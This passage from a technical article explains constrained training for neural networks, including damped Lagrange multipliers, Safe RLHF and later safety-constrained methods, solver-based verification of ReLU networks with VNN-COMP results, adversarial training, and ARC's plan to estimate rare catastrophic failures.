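The damped version adds ω(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) to the multiplier's update, where gₜ is the value of g at step t and ω is 1 in the table. When the violation is shrinking, this term is negative and slows the multiplier's growth. Control engineers call this rule a proportional-integral (PI) controller because the multiplier responds to both the current and the accumulated error. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) tested the rule against popular optimisers in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. On a support vector machine, it was the only method that reached the correct multipliers. They also explain why momentum, which often helps in ordinary training, can make the swings worse.

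The cosine problem can't be solved without damping, because its solution is a maximum of the Lagrangian in x and plain descent moves away from it. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the damped rule is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969 and adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian. Near the limit, this penalty is (ω/2)(g(x) − ε)². At the solution x = arcsin 0.6, the Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.25 and the penalty adds 0.64ω, so the solution becomes a local minimum once ω exceeds about 2. Ramirez and colleagues used ω = 12 and recovered arcsin ε at every limit they tested.

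Damping with too large an ω makes the problem ill-conditioned, which slows progress in some directions. The equivalence holds only if training takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. For other schemes, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the squared penalty explicitly.

### Tuning a penalty weight or a step size

The dual step size also has to be chosen, but less precisely than a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half of them in class 0, and required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as dual step sizes.

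| Method | Values that came within one point of 70% | Closest average probability | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0 of 20 | 75% | 74% |
| Adjusted multiplier | 15 of 20 | 70% | 84% |

Every step size from about 0.002 to 100 worked. The five that failed were all 0.001 or less, including zero, and moved the multiplier too slowly.

The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence. An average probability of 75% exceeds the requirement, and exceeding it lowers accuracy. The successful runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83, which lies between two of the penalty weights tested, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

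In a second experiment, they measured how long the search for a penalty coefficient can take. The experiment repeats a test from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), in which an MNIST classifier may use at most 50% of its weights. Coefficients of 0.001 and 1 left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights in use. Five more training runs, each with a coefficient between the two that had come closest to the target from above and below, led to 50.5%, which was within the tolerance of one percentage point. A constrained method can reach the target in one run, which would take about 8 minutes instead of 57 at the measured training times. But training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so the experiment shows only that the search takes time, not that a poorly chosen coefficient harms the model.

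Updating the multiplier added 5.2% to the training time in the first experiment and 1.6% in the second. Both increases are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller.

The remaining argument for constraints is accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 2% to 3% is a visible decision that others can question. This argument applies only when there is a meaningful limit to set. When a developer simply prefers shorter answers or smaller weights, any hard limit would be arbitrary, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend a penalty. They also advise enforcing simple limits directly where possible, for example by moving the weights back to the nearest allowed values after each training step.

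### Why rich model classes have small duality gaps

An adjusted multiplier can still fail if the duality gap is large. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.6, the best bound from any multiplier is 0.4, at λ = 1, while the true optimum is 0.8. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 60% and x = 0 otherwise would attain the bound, with an average sin x of 0.6 and an average cos x of 0.4.

A neural network can produce such a mixture without randomness, because it can output a different x for each input. If the limit applies to the average over inputs, the network can output π/2 for 60% of them and 0 for the rest, which brings the average of cos x down to 0.4 and closes the gap.

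Chamon and Ribeiro developed a general theory of learning under constraints in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020). Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, extended it to losses that are nonconvex even in the network's output. They first solve the problem over a convex class of functions, where the gap is zero, and then bound what is lost by using a network. If a network can approximate every function in the class with an average error of at most ν, the duality gap is at most

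(1 + Λ)Mν,

where M limits how fast the losses change with the output, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly stricter version of the problem. With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and Λ = 3, the gap is at most 0.04. Larger networks have a smaller ν, though its exact value is usually hard to determine. Requirements that are expensive to meet have larger multipliers, which loosen the bound.

The result has several conditions:

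- Some network must satisfy every constraint with room to spare.
- The losses must be convex in the network's output, or the task must be classification with two further properties. No single input may have a positive probability, and the class of functions must allow any two functions to be joined, one applying to some inputs and the other to the rest. The 60/40 mixture relies on both properties.
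- Averages over the training data must be close to the true averages for all possible weights.

The last condition concerns the objection that a model may meet a requirement in training but not on new data. Under the theorem, a constraint can exceed its limit on new data by an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The error is therefore about ten times as large for a requirement about a group that makes up 1% of the data as for a requirement about the whole dataset.

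For large networks, the error bound can also be too large to be useful. One version depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. Suppose the VC dimension of the MNIST classifier with 100 hidden neurons equals its number of weights and biases, 79,510. With 60,000 examples, the bound is then almost four times the largest possible loss. Fixed penalties have the same weakness, so it doesn't favour them over constraints, but it is a reason to test the finished model on separate data.

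The theory also assumes that training finds a global minimum of the Lagrangian, but the hardness results show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee this. Even if training does find one, Chamon and colleagues proved only that at least one global minimum nearly satisfies the constraints, and training may find a different one. Elenter and colleagues proved that every global minimum nearly satisfies them when the model class is rich enough, but they made stronger assumptions, including that the losses are convex.

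With the mixture, the network meets the limit of 0.6 on average but exceeds it on 60% of the inputs. If the requirement was meant to hold for each input, the problem with the small duality gap is the wrong one to solve, because it limits only the average.

### Penalising or limiting a language model's drift

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With r as the reward, π as the model being trained and π₀ as the starting model, the developer maximises

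E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. The constrained form is

maximise E[r] subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ Δ.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives both the penalty and the constraint forms and notes that their solutions are similar. If the developer could choose any probabilities for the answers, the problem would be convex. The solution would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Each limit Δ in the constraint form would correspond to some β.

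The effect of a penalty weight β again depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the starting model gives two answers with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the tuned model gives the better answer 73% of the time, with a divergence of 0.11 from the starting model. If another reward model scores the same answers 10 and 0, the same β gives the better answer 99.995% of the time, with a divergence of 0.69. Limiting the divergence to 0.11 instead gives 73% with either reward model.

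Drift isn't harmful in itself, so this is a case where a penalty is reasonable. Harmful answers are a stronger candidate for a constraint.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a constraint of this kind to a language model. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which also raised their rate of agreement to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall judgement. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, which is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

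They first wrote the requirement as C ≤ 0 for every response. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they replaced it with a condition on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where the developer sets d to control how likely harmful responses are. Gradient descent-ascent then adjusts the multiplier during training.

Three rounds of training reduced Alpaca-7B's share of harmful responses, as labelled by people, from 53.08% to 2.45% on prompts largely designed to test safety. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means they would prefer its answer in about 89% and 80% of comparisons respectively. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

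The constraint isn't the only cause of these gains, because each round also used new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A more direct test compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced, but still did worse than Safe RLHF. As in the experiment with the linear classifier, the weights were far apart, so a better one may lie between them.

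The average condition also permits rare but serious violations. If 98 responses have a cost of −1 and two have a cost of 10, the average is −0.78, which satisfies the constraint when d is zero.

The cost model can also be wrong. A version trained on data from all three rounds matched the human safety labels on 85.8% of test responses. Like other proxies, it may be least reliable on the responses that optimisation favours. If the cost model misses a harm, neither a constraint on C nor a penalty based on the same model will account for it. The 2.45% figure avoids this problem because it comes from human labels.

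### Later methods

If a fixed weight can work once it is known, a developer might compute it before training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) does this. It proves that, under suitable conditions, constrained alignment has no duality gap over all possible policies, and it gives an explicit formula for the function that the right multiplier minimises.

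In the two-answer example, suppose the answer with reward 1 is harmful, the answer with reward 0 is a refusal, β is 1, and at most 10% of answers may be harmful. With a weight of λ on harm, the tuned model gives the harmful answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ − 1)). This probability is 10% at λ = 3.2, so the developer can train once with that weight.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) objects that a real policy is a large neural network, which may not reach the exact optimum over all policies. Its method keeps adjusting the multiplier but damps the updates of both the multiplier and the policy to reduce oscillation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead.

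Other successors change what the constraint covers or when it applies. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than ordinary RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a single calibrated multiplier to trade reward against cost while the model generates text. The model's weights stay unchanged, so a developer could change the limit without retraining.

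Chittepu and colleagues address the problem of new data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). After training, the model must pass a safety test based on an upper confidence bound on its cost, which is stricter than testing the measured average. For example, suppose the limit is 5% harmful responses and the test uses 10,000 independent responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured rate must be below about 3.8% to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit.

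On three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both harmlessness and helpfulness compared with earlier methods. A safety test of this kind applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts, so it gives no assurance against users who look for new ways to provoke harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues had to settle for a limit on the average over examples. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead sets a limit on every example. Each training example gets its own multiplier, which grows while the model violates the limit on that example. For safety, the paper requires the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every harmless prompt. The second condition prevents the model from meeting the first by refusing everything.

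Some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, and their multipliers could then grow without bound. Hounie and colleagues therefore allow each example to exceed its limit by an amount u, but add a penalty of βu² to the objective, where β now controls how strongly the excess is penalised. The best choice is u = λ/(2β), so examples with larger multipliers may exceed their limits by more. With λ = 3 and β = 10, an example may exceed its limit by 0.15.

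This method was tested on small language models for safety, deciding when to call a software tool, and ranking search results. It reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance. But each multiplier is tied to a training example, so a new prompt has none. Meeting the limit on every training prompt makes violations on similar prompts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

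## What can a solver prove about a trained network?

After training, a solver can sometimes prove that a network meets a requirement on every allowed input, which constraints imposed during training can't guarantee. The solver keeps the weights fixed and searches for the allowed input on which the network does worst. If the network meets the requirement on that input, it also does so on every other allowed input.

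### The worst input as an optimisation problem

The standard example is robustness to small changes in an image. Suppose a classifier gives the image x̄ the correct label k. For every other label a, the solver has to

minimise oₖ(x) − oₐ(x) subject to |xⱼ − x̄ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j,

where oₖ and oₐ are the network's outputs for the two labels and ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel. If the minimum is above zero for every a, no allowed change can alter the label. An input with a value below zero is a counterexample. For a ReLU network with known weights, the big-M constraints turn the problem into a MILP.

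The solver can stop before closing the optimality gap, as soon as its lower bound rises above zero or it finds a counterexample. Local search is often enough to find a counterexample. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, found that a simple gradient method beat other local searches on large networks. But a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, and proving that is the harder task. Katz and colleagues (2017) showed that deciding such questions for ReLU networks is NP-complete.

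### Two neurons by hand

Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and take a network with two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 3) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The margin is f = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, and we want to prove that it is positive for every allowed input.

1. Bound each neuron. The first pre-activation lies between 1 and 5, and the second between −2 and 2. These ranges alone give f ≥ 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, which settles nothing.
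2. Fix the neurons whose sign is certain. The first is always on, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 3 and it needs no binary variable. Such a neuron is called stable. The second is unstable.
3. Relax the rest. If the second neuron's binary can take any value from 0 to 1, the big-M constraints allow h₂ to be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. The lowest margin is then −0.5, at (−1, −1), where the neuron has an input of zero but a relaxed output of 1.
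4. Branch. If the second neuron is off, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, which is at least 0.5. If it is on, f = 2x₂ + 2.5, which is also at least 0.5.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the property holds. The real network has a margin of exactly 0.5 at (−1, −1), so the bound is also the true minimum.

Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so a verifier is practical only if its relaxation in step 3 is tight enough to settle most cases early.

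### Tighter formulations

The big-M relaxation is loose because it uses only the range of the sum x₁ − x₂, and not the ranges of the two inputs. In *Strong Mixed-Integer Programming Formulations for Trained Neural Networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2020) add inequalities that use both. One of them in this example is

h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

The inequality h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is valid because h₂ is either 0 or x₁ − x₂, and neither exceeds x₁ + 1 when both inputs are at least −1. Substituting it gives f ≥ x₂ + 1.5 ≥ 0.5, which proves the property without branching.

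This formulation is the tightest possible linear description of a single ReLU whose inputs vary independently within fixed ranges. But it has one inequality for every subset of the neuron's inputs, or about 10³⁰ for a neuron with 100 inputs. Solvers therefore start from the big-M formulation and add only the inequalities that the current relaxed solution violates.

Even the full set treats each neuron separately, so some looseness remains in larger networks. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) uses a relaxation over matrices that also captures relations between neurons. Its bounds often matched the exact solution, though problems of this type quickly become too large for standard solvers.

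### Bound propagation

A general MILP solver works through a linear program at every node of its search tree, and this work is hard to spread over the thousands of parallel units in a GPU. The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces the linear program with a direct calculation. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the input. In the example, the upper line for h₂ is (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, so

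f ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

The lowest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes its term smaller. Here this gives −0.5, the same value as the linear program.

The α and β in α,β-CROWN are numbers that the verifier tunes to improve the bound. When it needs a line below a ReLU with pre-activation a, it can use any line αa with α between 0 and 1. The β values are Lagrange multipliers for the constraints added by branching, such as x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 when the second neuron is off. Every allowed choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust them by gradient ascent and stop at any time. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of branches at once. For small networks, α,β-CROWN also uses a MILP solver.

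A lower bound alone doesn't show how far it is from the true minimum. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines it with an upper bound from a local solver that represents each ReLU exactly with complementarity constraints. Branching continues until the two bounds are close, the lower bound proves the property, or the upper bound disproves it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this method was substantially faster than a MILP solver.

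### How large a network can be

Researchers measure progress in the field through an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which runs every tool on cloud machines of similar cost with a time limit for each problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that uses bound propagation but never branches proved only 544 properties.

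The table gives results for α,β-CROWN.

| Task | Weights and biases | Time limit per problem | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
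| ImageNet images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-10 images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The overall success rate of 94% depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third of them come from safeNLP, whose networks have only 128 hidden neurons. But the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets leave out images that basic bound propagation could already verify, so the rate on ordinary images would be higher.

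The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. Methods have improved a lot since the first verification of the ACAS Xu networks, which took between seconds and days per property and sometimes never finished. α,β-CROWN now needs about two seconds for many of these properties.

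Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, one of the leading tools, and one for α,β-CROWN. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounding errors, so a margin very close to zero can change sign. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

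### Transformers

The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They are deliberately small, and one standard component, layer normalisation, has been replaced. Even for these networks, and with each pixel allowed to change by at most 1/255 of its range, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in only 62% of cases.

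A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 benchmark problems. But the proposers had removed nearly all problems with counterexamples, so the benchmark can't be used to detect a tool that wrongly reports a proof. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Another benchmark includes image generators, some built from transformer layers, and its networks have up to 68 million weights. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 problems, but only five input numbers vary in each.

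Frontier language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3, from 2020, had more than two million times as many weights as the larger of the two vision transformers. The inputs to a language model are also harder to describe, since prompts are sequences of words rather than small changes to one image. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof about a model that generates text, though they cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards one.

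### Training networks that are easier to analyse

Since unstable neurons and loose bounds cause most of the work, a developer can discourage them during training. Calvin Tsay's *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* adds three kinds of penalty to the loss:

- The first penalises the width of each neuron's range, which determines the big-M constants.
- The second penalises unstable neurons. In the example, a bias of 2 on the second neuron would shift its range to 0–4 and remove the need to branch, though the network would then compute a different function.
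- The third penalises the gap between the network's output at a training point and the lowest output that the relaxation allows there. At (−1, −1) this gap is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

Gradient descent can minimise all three. Interval bounds use the same multiplications and maxima as the network's output, so backpropagation works on them too. The multipliers of the relaxed linear program give the gradient of the gap. The penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude, while accuracy remained competitive.

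Pruning has a similar effect. Removing a weight w on an input that ranges from l to u narrows the neuron's range by |w|(u − l), and this narrowing accumulates over the layers. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, tested more than 1,000 networks and found speedups of 10 to 10,000 times, with the largest gains for the most complex networks.

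Both papers study small networks that replace a computationally demanding simulation inside a larger optimisation problem. The same savings may not carry over to the related task of proving a classifier robust.

### Adversarial training as robust optimisation

A developer can also train directly for the worst case. Adversarial training is a form of robust optimisation:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(h(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ),

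where the maximum is over all changes δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every input j. The weights have to do well against the worst allowed change to each example.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst change shifts each coordinate of the input by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, for a total reduction of ε Σⱼ|wⱼ|. The classifier w = (0.3, 0.1) from an earlier example has a margin of 1 on the input (3, 1). With ε = 0.5, its worst-case margin is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

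For a neural network, computing the inner maximum is as hard as verification. Madry and colleagues (2018) approximate it by taking a few gradient steps that raise the loss, moving the input back into the allowed range after each step. This finds a bad input but not always the worst, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, usually computed with interval arithmetic. A low upper bound guarantees a low worst-case loss, but because the bound is loose, training to minimise it reduces accuracy. Some current methods minimise a weighted combination of the two bounds.

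Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with such a combination for the 2026 competition. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the classifiers.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven accuracy under any allowed change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
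| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training a network to withstand changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers its ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. The cases the solver leaves undecided make networks hard to compare. The wide network's true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% and the standard network's from 66.0% to 72.6%, so either could be more robust.

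### What a proof covers

A solver's proof about a trained network holds for every input in the stated set, unlike the limits on averages that developers use in training. It doesn't apply outside that set, and it establishes only the specified property. A classifier that is provably robust to small pixel changes may still misclassify an image if the camera tilts.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how much a proof can leave out, even in a simple language task. Its networks sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and used a language model to turn every version into a point with 30 coordinates. They then took the smallest box containing these points and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

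α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A proof doesn't cover a rewording that falls outside the box, and it takes for granted the language model that produced the numbers. A counterexample, in turn, may be a point that no real sentence produces.

"Never give a harmful answer" is harder still, because there is no agreed formula for harm. A developer could use a second network to score the answers and include that network in the program. The image-generator benchmark already does this, with one network drawing a car at a given distance and another estimating the distance from the picture. But such a proof shows only that the two networks agree. If a learned cost model scored the answers, a solver could at best prove that no answer in the set gets a bad score.

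### Estimating rare failures instead

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for something weaker than proof. It wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would fail catastrophically, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one ARC researcher's personal view of this plan.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a million random test prompts produce no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a model would fail about 3,000 times in a billion prompts.

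ARC's estimators start from a description of the inputs and calculate what the network does to them. In the two-neuron example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal instead of limited to a range. Then x₁ − x₂ is normal with variance 2, and h₂ averages 1/√π, or 0.56. A similar formula gives 3.01 for h₁, so we can calculate that the margin averages 1.94 without running the network on any inputs.

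In deeper networks, the pre-activations are no longer normally distributed. ARC's method tracks their cumulants (the mean, the variance and further measures of a distribution's shape) from one layer to the next. For fully connected networks with random weights, it estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. ARC conjectures that an estimator at least as good as sampling exists for random networks of every architecture, and calls this conjecture the Matching Sampling Principle.

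These estimators never assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Suppose we want to know whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We score each number 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, then estimate the average score. If 60 of the first 100 numbers have an even number, sampling estimates the average as 0.2. ARC's approach starts by assuming that the two cases are equally common and that the scores of different numbers are unrelated. It therefore adds the 100 known scores, counts the rest as zero, and gets an average of 20/2³⁰, or practically zero.

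That answer is reliable only if the assumption behind it holds, and trained networks break such assumptions because training gives their weights structure. ARC plans to watch the training run, record structure as it forms and use it to correct the estimate. Looking only at the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from running it, and the same could be true of a network. According to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure in this way. It has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as users' prompts to a chatbot.

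Training against the estimate also risks favouring models whose failures the estimator underestimates, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, and ARC doesn't have one yet. Like a proof, the plan also needs a mathematical definition of a bad outcome, although the definition could be far too slow to compute in practice. The author considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.
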